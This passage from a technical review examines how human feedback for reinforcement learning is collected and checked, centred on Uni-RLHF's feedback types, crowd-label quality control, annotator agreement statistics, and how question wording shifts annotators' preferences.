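**Comparative feedback** trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss. The same loss function also allows weaker preferences, such as (0.75, 0.25) for "slightly better". With (1, 0), the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two predicted totals widens, but with (0.75, 0.25) it is lowest when the gap is about 1.1, so the reward model learns a slight preference.

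In **attribute feedback**, annotators answer questions about separate qualities, such as speed and caution, and never judge which clip is better overall. From their answers, a network learns to give each clip a strength between 0 and 1 for every quality, using the same formula for each quality separately. Suppose clip A gets 0.4 for speed and 0.9 for caution, and clip B gets 0.8 and 0.2. A user who wants a careful driver sets a target of 0.5 for speed and 1 for caution. The system measures the distance from each clip to the target, 0.14 for A and 0.85 for B, and records a preference for A.

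Many such computed preferences train a reward model that takes the target as an extra input. The agent can then change its behaviour when the user changes the target, without any new labels. But with a target of 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for caution, the system prefers clip B, in which the car crashes. Annotators can't prevent this, because nobody asked them about collisions. Whoever writes the list of qualities has to think of everything that matters, much as the designer of a reward function does. Yuan and colleagues collected attribute labels for a walking robot, covering its speed, stride, preferred leg, torso height and resemblance to a human.

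**Evaluative feedback** concerns one clip at a time. The system adds up the predicted rewards for the clip, rescales the total to a number R between 0 and 1, and divides this range into one band per rating. If b_i and b_{i+1} are the edges of band i, the probability of rating i should be

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies inside the band, so the minus sign makes that band the most likely rating. The paper's formula omits the minus sign, presumably a misprint, and would make that band the least likely.

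Suppose the bands are equally wide and the reward model gives clip A an R of 0.5. The probabilities of "bad", "average" and "good" are then 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. If the annotator chooses "good", training raises R. The probability of "good" is 0.39 when R is 0.8, and only 0.43 when R reaches its maximum of 1, so a practical version would need to multiply the exponent by a constant to make the probabilities differ more.

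**Visual feedback** trains a network to produce saliency maps instead of training a reward model. An object detector first draws boxes around everything it recognizes, and the annotator removes the boxes that don't matter, such as one around a parked car on the far side of the road. The network learns from these answers to rate each pixel's importance from 0 to 1. The policy receives the resulting map along with the camera image. The paper is inconsistent about whether the boxes apply to a whole clip or a single frame. The difference matters for clip A, because the stopped car changes position in the image as the agent approaches.

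**Keypoint feedback** also gives the policy a subgoal: a network learns to predict the state at the nearest keypoint from the current state, and the policy receives this prediction as input. The nearest keypoint is a questionable choice for clip A. At step 20, the nearest keypoint in time is step 12, where the car braked, but a driver should be preparing for the turn at step 30. The published loss also has a misplaced minus sign, so minimizing it would push the predictions away from the keypoints. Anyone reusing the encodings should work from the code rather than the paper's formulas.

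Boxes and keypoints can make learning easier, but they can't replace a hand-designed reward as comparisons can. When people provide only boxes or keypoints, the agent still needs a reward from another source.

Yuan and colleagues concentrated on comparisons because comparisons apply to almost any task and crowd workers need little training to make them. The paper includes smaller experiments with attribute and keypoint feedback but none with evaluative or visual feedback.

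### Testing the query sampler and keypoints

To find out whether the choice of queries matters with human annotators, Yuan and colleagues gathered three new batches of 100 crowd labels for each of two D4RL tasks. For one batch, the sampler chose all 100 pairs at random. For another, it began with 20 random pairs, trained several reward models on the answers, and added the 40 pairs on which their predictions varied most. It then retrained the models and chose 40 more. The last batch followed the same schedule but used entropy, a measure of how uncertain a reward model is about the answer. The researchers trained IQL agents on each batch with three seeds. For the Hopper medium-replay file, the normalised scores were:

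| Sampler | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.75 | 5.27 |
| Disagreement | 63.28 | 8.58 |
| Entropy | 44.53 | 6.83 |

The gap of about 20 points between random and disagreement sampling is large compared with the variation between runs. However, the three seeds seem to repeat only the training and not the labelling, since the paper describes one batch of labels per sampler. If the random sampler happened to choose 100 uninformative pairs, or its annotators labelled unusually badly, all three runs would be equally affected. A few fresh batches per sampler would show how much of the gap was due to chance. Entropy sampling also did hardly better than random sampling, which is odd because both uncertainty rules beat random sampling on B-Pref's Quadruped task.

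The other task was a medium-sized AntMaze, where the paper reports 46.95 for random, 64.43 for disagreement and 62.69 for entropy. Two of these results are probably copying errors. The random result, including its standard deviation of 11.91, is identical to the result in the paper's main tables for a different algorithm, CQL, on the same maze. The entropy result is identical to the main result for IQL. The main experiments used the full label sets, and new experiments with 100 labels would be very unlikely to reproduce both results to two decimal places. Hopper is therefore the only usable evidence for the samplers.

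Disagreement sampling also makes annotators wait while the system retrains its reward models between rounds. And because those models chose the pairs, the resulting labels may suit similar models better than others, which is a drawback if the labels are meant for everyone.

The keypoint test used Maze2D, in which an agent must navigate a maze to a target and stay there. Annotators watched recordings and marked important moments, mainly turns and other key movements. Yuan and colleagues then trained TD3BC with and without the predicted keypoints, again with three seeds.

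| Maze | Without keypoints | With keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 131.7 ± 33.3 |
| Large | 97.1 ± 25.4 | 150.6 ± 60.2 |

The average more than doubled in the medium maze and rose by 55% in the large one, but there were only three runs per condition and their results varied greatly. The gain is about 2.5 times its standard error in the medium maze and 1.4 times in the large one, so the first improvement is fairly likely to be real, while the second could easily be chance.

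Even if the improvement is real, it is unclear how much the human annotators contributed, because the paper doesn't compare their subgoals with ones chosen by a simple program. Such a program could find the turns in a recorded path, or mark every fiftieth step, and the agent might benefit just as much.

### What the five kinds leave out

In all five kinds of feedback, the annotator reacts to behaviour that the system selected. Someone who sees clip B can say it is worse than clip A or draw a box around the stopped car, but can't show the agent when to brake. In their survey, Metz and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by, among other things, whether a person evaluates, instructs or describes; whether the person chooses what to comment on or waits for a query; and whether the feedback concerns observed or imagined behaviour.

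Richer feedback isn't always better. Metz and colleagues suggest that if a task needs rare expertise, a system should let experts instruct the agent or describe what they know, because it can't ask them many questions. If almost anyone can judge the task, simplicity and cost may matter more. This is a reasonable argument for asking crowd workers to make comparisons, since they can easily tell a walking robot from a falling one.

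Two of RLHF-Blender's five kinds of feedback let a person supply behaviour. In corrective feedback, the person selects a point in a recording and enters a better action. In demonstrative feedback, the person performs the task. The other three are ratings, comparisons and descriptive feedback, such as highlighting an important part of the image.

To combine such different inputs, Metz and colleagues suggest a framework that Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020. It treats all feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the person chooses option c with probability

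$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

R(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour the option stands for, and the sum covers every option the person had. If the options are clips A and B and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a demonstration, the options are all the ways the person could have driven through the crossing, and there are too many to add up.

Researchers have found ways around this. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as a clip that the person prefers to random behaviour, so an ordinary comparison loss can handle it. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) interprets many kinds of feedback as orderings, in which some behaviour ranks above other behaviour. Corrections fit easily into either approach, since the corrected version of a clip is presumably better than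 the original.

### How other tools compare

Like Uni-RLHF, RLHF-Blender has a sampler, a web interface and a translator, but it is designed for studying the annotators. Each stored answer has four parts: the behaviour it refers to, whether it concerns that behaviour as a whole or some feature of it, the answer itself, and additional data such as the time and a code for the user. The record of a correction to clip B would contain the step, the action "brake", the time and the user. With these records, a researcher can check whether people become less consistent as they tire, or whether one annotator disagrees with all the others. Uni-RLHF's published encodings have no field for the annotator or the time.

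Later tools have broader aims. Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier platforms, including Uni-RLHF, for letting people respond only when prompted. Their general framework, *SHARPIE*, is for experiments in which several people and agents may work together, instruct each other or hand over control. One of its eight planned uses is reward annotation, in which a person scores an agent as it moves through a maze.

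NiceWebRL turns simulated environments into online experiments, in which people usually act in the environment themselves. A researcher builds an experiment from stages in which participants read instructions, answer questions or play. To avoid delays, the server computes the result of every possible action in advance and sends all the results to the participant's browser. The browser shows the right one as soon as the participant presses a key, so the software can record response times accurately. This approach becomes impractical when there are very many possible actions, as with D4RL's robots, whose joints can move by any amount. The environments also have to be written with Jax, a Python library for fast numerical computing.

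| Tool | What it standardises | Use with people | Status when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-Blender (2023) | Format for answers, including corrections and demonstrations | No large user study | Under development |
| Uni-RLHF (2024) | Format for answers, label sets and training code | About 100 crowd workers | Released with label sets |
| SHARPIE (2025) | Connections between environments, people and agents | No user study reported | Under active development |
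| NiceWebRL (2025) | Stages of an experiment and recording of play | Three case studies, one with 30 participants | Released with working examples |

Uni-RLHF has the strongest record as a labelling tool, because crowd workers used it to produce a large body of labels. But Yuan and colleagues did not study the interface itself. They did not measure, for example, how often people pressed the wrong button. The NiceWebRL case studies show that its software works with online participants, but the tasks were quite different from comparing clips.

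None of the four papers says who will maintain the software or for how long. This is a serious gap because a web platform depends on other software that keeps changing, and researchers can't repeat a study with an annotation tool that no longer runs. Researchers also haven't settled on a common base. SHARPIE and NiceWebRL are new systems rather than extensions of the earlier two.

### A standard format and a standard procedure

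A standard format determines how researchers record an answer, while a standard procedure covers how they obtain it, from the choice of annotators to the rules for discarding answers.

Uni-RLHF supplies a format for all five kinds of feedback and a procedure for comparative, attribute and keypoint feedback. For these three, Yuan and colleagues publish the instructions their annotators received. They also gave annotators five worked examples per task and checked some answers against experts' answers. Other teams can follow the same steps, but the platform also lets them write their own instructions, skip the checks and still produce files in the standard format.

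RLHF-Blender supplies a format for labels but leaves the procedure for collecting them open, so that its users can vary it and measure the effect. SHARPIE offers a common way to connect people to environments but no fixed way to collect labels. NiceWebRL has no label format, but it makes much of a procedure easy to share because one program contains the instructions, the order of the tasks and the rules for ending them. Another team can run the program to give its participants the same experiment, although it still has to find similar participants.

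The same file of ratings can produce two different rewards, so the feedback format alone doesn't determine what an agent learns. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains its reward model to predict the rating itself and penalizes the squared error. If "bad", "average" and "good" are 0, 1 and 2, this treats the two gaps as equally large. Uni-RLHF's bands can have different widths, so they don't need this assumption.

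For comparing methods, a shared procedure matters more than a shared format. Converting comparisons from one format to another takes a few lines of code, but no program can work out afterwards what the annotators would have answered under different instructions. If the two imaginary teams that scored 74 and 62 on medium Walker2d had both stored their answers in Uni-RLHF's format, the difference between their scores would be just as hard to explain.

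If the teams used the published answers for that dataset, they would all have the same labels and could compare their algorithms fairly. Those answers would be less useful for testing Team A's new rule for choosing queries, because they cover only the pairs that Yuan and colleagues selected. Team A could hide the 2,000 published answers, let each rule choose 500 to reveal, and train on those. This would need no new annotation, but it would test the rule only on those pairs. To test it on the whole dataset, Team A would need its own annotators.

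## How crowd labels are collected and checked

A team that hires its own annotators has to explain the task to them and decide which answers to keep. Yuan and colleagues did this for 30 tasks and published much of their procedure, so readers can see how the labels were produced and where mistakes could have been missed.

### From instructions to labels

The roughly 100 crowd workers were aged 18 to 45 and came from a wide range of professions. None had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics.

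Annotators first read a description of the task. For the one-legged Hopper, the goal is to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. Annotators should prefer a robot that hops normally to one that lands badly or is about to fall. If both hop normally, they should choose the one that travels farther. If both are unsteady, they should choose the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or travels farther. If these rules don't decide between the two, they may answer "equal". The description doesn't explain how to choose when one unsteady robot stays upright for longer but the other gets farther, or how to judge energy use from a video.

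Each task had five worked examples in which the researchers, acting as experts, answered queries and explained their reasoning in detail. For the five Atari games, they also asked annotators to play for at least ten minutes. This probably helps, since someone who has never played Q*bert can't easily tell which hops in a two-second clip are useful.

As the next safeguard, Yuan and colleagues labelled a small set of queries themselves, compared the annotators' answers with their own, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They presumably discarded all of a person's labels together, since a single label is either right or wrong. Such check queries are a common form of quality control. Cai and Li (2025) call them "golden questions" in *Users as Annotators*. They work best when annotators can't tell them from ordinary queries, but Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they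 hid theirs.

The researchers also reviewed the labels during collection and improved the task descriptions to address the problems they found. This should make later answers better, but early and late answers for the same task may have followed slightly different instructions.

### How much the label sets contain

Each query has two clips, so a task with 2,000 queries and 200 steps per clip contributes 800,000 steps. The published list of label sets gives these totals:

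| Domain | Tasks | Queries per task | Steps per clip | Clip length on screen | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 9 | 2,000 | 200 | 4 s | 7.2 million |
| AntMaze | 6 | 2,000 | 200 | 4 s | 4.8 million |
| Adroit | 6 | 2,000 | 50 | 3.3 s | 1.2 million |
| Driving | 3 | 2,000 | 50 | 3.3 s | 0.6 million |
| Atari | 5 | 2,000 | 40 | 2 s | 0.8 million |
| Walking robot (attribute feedback) | 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 4 s | 1.6 million |

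The 29 tasks with 2,000 queries each and the one with 4,000 total 62,000 queries and 16.2 million steps. Many of these steps are repeats. For example, the 800,000 steps for HalfCheetah's medium-replay task come from a file that contains far fewer, so the same step must often appear in several clips. The query count understates the work on the walking robot, because annotators judged five qualities in each query.

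The list has no label sets for Adroit's three expert files, yet Yuan and colleagues report scores for agents trained with crowd labels on those files. They may have left these sets out of the list or reused a reward model trained on other labels. Repeating those three results requires knowing which they did.

### What the 98% test measured

Yuan and colleagues tested their procedure on a single task, in which a car turns left at a crossing. They labelled 300 clips themselves, then had "five crowdsourcing instances", presumably five annotators, label 100 clips each under three conditions. Annotators saw only the task description in the first condition. The second added the five worked examples, and the third added the filter. Agreement with the experts rose at each stage, reaching 98% in the third.

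The instructions for this task tell annotators to prefer, in order, a car that reaches the finish, a car that stays on the road without a collision, and the car with the higher average speed. Annotators may answer "equal" if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. A program with access to the simulator's records could apply all of these rules. The experts who supplied the reference answers were on the team that wrote the rules. The test therefore shows that untrained people can learn to apply a short list of explicit rules to videos, but it provides little evidence of how well they judge behaviour the rules don't cover.

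Even for rule-following, 98% is surprisingly high. In each five-second clip, the cars travel about 50 metres, so a speed difference of 0.2 metres per second changes the distance by only one metre. People would struggle to see this in a video. Either few pairs were that close in speed, or the interface displayed the speeds.

The other 29 tasks leave more room for disagreement. In the two other driving tasks, speed decides a query only if the cars differ by more than 3 metres per second, and "equal" is for cars that differ by less than 0.2, so the rules don't cover two cars that both keep to the correct lane but differ by 1 metre per second. For the walking robot, annotators had to decide which of two clips looked more like a human. Yuan and colleagues ran a small check on the trained robot agent rather than on the labels. They set the agent to three levels of human likeness and asked five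 people, who didn't know the settings, to pick the most and least human-like videos. All five identified the most human-like video correctly, and four identified the least. The labels must therefore have contained some shared idea of human likeness, at least for differences as large as those between the three settings.

The filter also makes the 98% harder to interpret. Suppose that, before filtering, five annotators agree with the experts on 99%, 98%, 97%, 85% and 70% of queries, an average of 89.8%. A threshold of 90% removes the last two and raises the average to 98%, although no annotator has become more accurate. If the researchers filtered on one set of queries and measured agreement on another, the 98% is a fair estimate for the labels they kept, but if they used the same queries for both, it is partly a result of the selection. It isn't clear from their description which they did.

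The test covered only five of about 100 annotators, so there is also a good chance it missed the least careful ones. Hundreds of answers from five people can show precisely how accurate those five are, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest.

### Missing information

Yuan and colleagues don't report the accuracy threshold, the number of check queries or the share of labels they rejected, so readers can't tell how strict the filter was. If an annotator must get 18 of 20 check queries right, someone whose true accuracy is 80% still passes about one time in five, and someone at 95% fails about one time in 13. With 100 check queries and the same 90% threshold, the less accurate annotator would pass less than 1% of the time. A "small" check set, as they describe theirs, may therefore let through a fair number of careless annotators.

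They also don't give the rate or method of pay. Being paid a fixed amount per answer gives people a reason to hurry that hourly pay doesn't. Without these details, a team that wants to copy the procedure can't work out what it would cost.

The most serious omission is agreement between annotators. The paper doesn't mention giving the same query to more than one person, apart from the left-turn test, where several people may have seen the same clips. For the other tasks, no published figure shows how often two annotators would agree, so readers can't tell whether 2% or 25% of the labels would change if someone else had answered.

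### Asking several people

Repeated labelling can both improve labels and measure their quality. If three people each answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five people, this rises to 94%.

Voting improves label accuracy but requires several answers per query. A budget of 2,000 answers covers 2,000 queries with one answer each, or about 667 with three. For training a reward model, the larger number of noisier labels may well be better, since simulated experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that extra labels can make up for many wrong ones. Voting also helps less when annotators make the same mistakes, for example when most of them misread an ambiguous instruction and outvote the one who understood it.

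Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a much more thorough and laborious procedure in *OSReward*. They needed reliable human verdicts to test how well AI models judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. Six graduate students in computer science tried out the software themselves before they started annotating. For each recording, which could be up to 100 steps long, an annotator went through every screenshot, action and written thought of the agent, then chose success or failure and wrote down the reasons.

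Three annotators independently judged each of 1,128 recordings, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers then examined the remaining 282 together and settled each verdict by discussion rather than by majority vote. The annotators' written reasons gave the reviewers something specific to assess. The review also removed 109 recordings with quality problems, leaving 1,019. When the researchers later re-examined 373 candidates for a subset of especially hard cases, they still found 18 wrong labels.

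The whole process took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each recording that remained, compared with an estimated 170 hours for all of Uni-RLHF's queries. But Sun and colleagues were building a test set, and they argue that each item in a test set has to be trustworthy on its own, a standard training data doesn't need to meet. They labelled their own training set of nearly 100,000 samples with AI models and no new human annotation, keeping only recordings on which the models largely agreed.

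The same study illustrates the problem of shared mistakes, using AI judges instead of people. A majority vote of the top three models was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single model, because the models tended to fail on the same recordings. In 99% of cases, at least one model in the pool gave the correct verdict, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

Uni-RLHF's labels are mainly training data, so they don't need 47 minutes each. But other researchers also use them to compare methods, and it helps to know how noisy the labels are when doing so. To measure this, a second person could have answered one query in ten. This would have added 6,200 queries, or only about 17 hours of work at ten seconds each. Each task would have had at least 200 repeated queries, enough to estimate an agreement rate of around 80% to within about six points.

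### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be misleading because people who guess also agree some of the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The numbers from Sun and colleagues make a convenient example. When three annotators split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees. The average agreement between two annotators is therefore 75% plus a third of 25%, or 83.3%. In the final set, 43.2% of the recordings are successes and 56.8% are failures. Two people who guessed in these proportions without watching anything would agree with probability 0.432² + 0.568², or 0.509. Kappa is then

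$$\kappa = \frac{0.833 - 0.509}{1 - 0.509} \approx 0.66$$

The annotators' 83.3% agreement is thus about two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Sun and colleagues report 0.797 for a "calibrated" version of Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa that can also handle missing answers. The calibration must raise the value considerably. With two possible answers, annotators who guess in the same proportions agree at least half the time, so without calibration, 83.3% agreement can't give a value above about 0.67.

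Correcting for chance would probably lower Uni-RLHF's 98% agreement only slightly. If annotators chose each of the two clips 45% of the time and "equal" 10% of the time, they would agree by chance on 41.5% of queries, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.97. The correction would matter more for a task where nearly every answer is the same. If 90% of the answers were "equal", two people who guessed at that rate would agree on at least 81% of queries.

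### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rate and the correct answers together. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's choice on each query. It then counts how often each annotator matched those guesses and estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

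Suppose it concludes that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers clip B, and the others prefer clip A. If both clips were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of B are

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{(0.6/0.4)^2} = \frac{19}{2.25} \approx 8.4$$

The method would therefore give B an 89% probability of being better, while a majority vote would choose A. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, so it can also detect annotators who answer "equal" far too often.

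Researchers have since applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Crowd-PrefRL (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2025) combines preferences from a varied crowd using techniques for merging the outputs of several classifiers when the correct answers are unknown. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), people judge single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing clips. The method also chooses which actions they judge, picking those where the agent is most uncertain.

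Their method builds on an earlier algorithm called Advise, in which C is the probability that a person's feedback is correct and Δ is the number of "right" answers minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action. The feedback multiplies the weight of that action in the policy by

$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}$$

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the weight rises 16-fold. With C = 0.5 the weight never changes, so the feedback has no effect. With C = 0.2 the weight falls to a sixteenth of its value, because feedback from someone who is usually wrong is still informative when C is known. Advise requires a value for C in advance and assumes that all feedback comes from one person. Erskine and colleagues instead estimate C for each person as the feedback arrives.

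They tested the method on three small games and a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. Asking about uncertain actions sped up learning in most of these tasks, and the method beat the alternatives on glucose control. They call the results preliminary. The method coped with simulated errors, but a program produced all the feedback, so the experiments don't show whether it can handle the errors real crowds make. The agent also received the environment's own reward throughout, so the feedback supplemented a hand-designed reward, whereas Uni-RLHF's labels are meant to replace one.

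Methods like that of Dawid and Skene need several answers to the same query and a code for each annotator. Uni-RLHF's published format provides neither, so other researchers can't use these methods to clean up the existing labels.

Cai and Li propose a way to check the labels of chatbot users without repeated answers to the same question. Each user sees two replies to their own question and picks one, and nobody else receives that question, so the choice can't be compared with other people's. They propose taking the two replies from different models, one of which is known to be better. If attentive users choose the better model's reply 70% of the time, someone who picks at random will choose it 50% of the time, and someone halfway between them will choose it 60% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these rates and keeps only the labels of attentive users.

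Researchers could adapt this check to robots. D4RL's medium-expert files contain behaviour from a better and a worse policy, so a platform could sometimes show annotators a clip from each. After 100 such pairs, the estimate of how often an annotator prefers the better policy's clip would have a standard error of about five points, enough to distinguish 70% from 50%. The platform would still have to record who gave each answer.

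### Label noise in language-model data

Human preference labels for language models can be noisy when nobody filters them strictly. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot replies, with the judgements of eight strong reward models. For 7.1% of the labels, none of the eight agreed with the human choice, and for another 18.7% only one to three did. The reward models can be wrong too, so the researchers had three people judge 160 of the comparisons again. When all eight models and a majority of these people rejected a label, the cause was a plain labelling mistake in 64% of cases. According to *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), reward models have a high loss on noisy preferences during training and often fail to predict them. Uni-RLHF's users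 could look for these signs without annotator codes, but a correct label on an unusual pair may also produce a high loss. The error rates for chatbot replies don't carry over to robots, since it is usually easier to see that a robot has fallen than to decide which of two replies is more helpful.

### Does filtering remove differences of taste?

A filter that keeps only annotators who agree with experts may remove attentive people whose preferences differ. Suppose someone prefers a fast robot with a lurching gait to a slower one that walks smoothly. Under Uni-RLHF's instructions for Walker2d, that answer is wrong. If several check queries contain such a pair, this person's accuracy falls below the threshold and the filter discards all of their labels, including those for pairs where everyone agrees. The label set then reflects the researchers' preferences, even though the project set out to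 use human judgement in place of a reward function designed by experts.

Cai and Li's method has a similar difficulty. A user who likes both models equally, perhaps because the weaker one gives shorter replies, chooses the better model half the time, so the method can't distinguish them from someone who clicks at random. Cai and Li also point out that a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be an attentive user in a population that prefers it 60% of the time, or a mostly inattentive user in a population that always prefers it. The algorithm needs outside information to tell these cases apart.

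Defenders of filtering can reply that annotators were hired to apply a stated goal. A researcher who wants a robot to walk without falling is entitled to define success that way, and an annotator who rewards lurching hasn't done the job. Mixed tastes also make poor training data for a single policy. If 60% of annotators prefer smooth walking and 40% prefer speed, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the smooth clip a total reward only 0.4 higher than the fast one. A weak preference shared by everyone would produce the same difference, and training may result in a compromise that neither group wanted.

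The reply is convincing for the left-turn task, where preferring the car that crashed is almost certainly a mistake rather than a matter of taste. It is less convincing for judgements of how human a walk looks, because the researchers have no special authority on that question.

Yeh and colleagues found that labels that all eight reward models and the new annotators rejected were mostly errors, which suggests that filtering out such labels would mostly remove mistakes. In groups where the new annotators often disagreed with one another, only 2% of the unreliability came from mislabelling, while 94% came from subjective questions, different criteria, or different thresholds for applying the same criteria. If the same is true of robot labels, filters should rely on clear cases. Researchers could have several experts answer each candidate check query and keep only the queries on which all the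 experts agree. A person who fails many of these is probably careless, while someone with unusual taste would still pass. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether their experts agreed with one another.

Researchers who want to study how annotators' tastes differ need the labels that a filter would discard, along with codes that identify who gave each label. For example, Kim and colleagues' method for grouping users with similar preferences couldn't find a minority group if its labels had been deleted.

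Annotators may disagree even when they are careful and have the same tastes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions without holding an opinion, make up a preference on the spot from cues in the context, or interpret the same question differently. Their main concern is value judgements, where this is more likely than in a comparison of two hopping robots. A platform can test for unstable answers by showing the same person the same pair again later, with the clips in the opposite positions. This distinguishes someone who consistently prefers the lurching robot from someone who switches robots and may have had no real preference.

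## How the question and the interface change the answer

Showing an annotator the same two clips again tests whether their answer is stable, but only for one wording of the question and one screen layout. Another team may word the question differently, forbid ties or put extra information next to the videos. If such choices change the answers, two label sets for the same task may measure different things, even when every annotator was careful.

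### Reward collected or quality of choices

Researchers who train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula usually assume that annotators compare the total reward in each clip of an episode, called the clip's partial return. Another view is that annotators judge how well the agent chose its actions. Each choice worse than the best available one lowers the total reward the agent can still reach, and the clip's regret is the sum of these losses. An agent that always makes the best available choice has zero regret, even if it collects no reward during the clip.

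When every action has a predictable result, the definition comes down to

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V(\text{end})\right]$$

where V is the highest total reward the agent could collect from that position to the end of the episode.

Suppose a delivery van moves on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point the first time the van reaches it, and reaching the destination adds 50 points and ends the episode. The van starts five moves from its destination, with no coins on the way, so the best possible total is 45. In clip A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on each. In clip B, it makes three moves straight towards the destination.

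| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best total still to come | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (0 + 42) = 3 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

An annotator who judges by partial return prefers A, and one who judges by regret prefers B. The difference is 3 points in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each annotator a 95% chance of choosing the option they prefer.

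The two accounts agree if both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the episode, because no reward is then left to come. They differ for short clips, which annotators usually see. In the Uni-RLHF instructions for Hopper, the rule about imminent falls is closer to regret, since a fall reduces future reward, and the rule about distance is closer to partial return.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 experiment in which regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it were better. Some newer methods build on this finding. In *PAWS*, for example, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) train a network to give each step an advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, instead of a reward.

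Simulated annotators can also follow either account. B-Pref's scripted teachers compare clips by adding up their rewards. Taranovic and colleagues use a program that picks the clip whose actions an expert policy would have been more likely to take.

### Three ways to influence the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could make people answer according to one account or the other. Participants first played a delivery game much like the example, learning how it worked and how many points everything was worth. They then compared clips, most of which were three moves long. Because participants knew the rewards, the researchers could calculate both quantities for every clip and see which better predicted the answers.

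In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's partial return on the screen, others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but each number shifted answers towards the preference model based on it. This method isn't practical for real labelling, because it requires already knowing the reward that the labels are collected to infer.

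The second experiment trained participants instead. They learned to calculate partial return or regret, practised with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. Both groups' answers shifted as intended. The trained groups also saw a different question from the control group, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training.

In the third experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret. The partial-return question had a small but significant effect on the answers, while the regret question had no significant effect.

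The researchers also trained reward functions on the labels, using the formula for the intended account. They counted how often the resulting policy was nearly optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

| Change | People with and without it | Intended account | Answers shifted? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | 39 and 42 | Partial return | Yes | Better |
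| Number on screen | 43 and 42 | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training | 10 and 10 | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Training | 10 and 10 | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | 10 and 10 | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | 10 and 10 | Regret | No | Better |
| New question | 9 and 9 | Partial return | Slightly | Better |
| New question | 9 and 9 | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

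Learned rewards got worse in only one case, because of a weakness of partial return. Comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the constant added to each step's reward, so the van may learn to keep moving and never arrive. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can determine the constant, and just 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind. The control group labelled the same pairs, but its labels gave better results, probably because untrained people favoured progress towards the destination and the reward model learned to reward it directly.

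Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a second game, in which they judged a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations tired the participants, who did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained group's answers already fitted regret better than the other trained group's answers fitted partial return.

In a further experiment, the delivery game had tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so a sensible choice could turn out badly. Regret excludes this bad luck, while a third measure, the change in expected return, includes it. The researchers tried to steer answers towards the third measure by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers shifted significantly towards regret instead, so even people who study the wording of such questions can't reliably predict its effect.

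The evidence that showing a number affects answers is fairly strong, because each group had about 40 people. The other experiments had nine or ten per group, and their tests may overstate the certainty because they treat each label as a separate observation although each person gave 50. The researchers also judged the learned rewards from graphs, without significance tests. In the spaceship game, the rewards improved under regret although the labels had not measurably changed, so some of the improvements in the table could be due to chance.

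### Comparing groups instead of pairs

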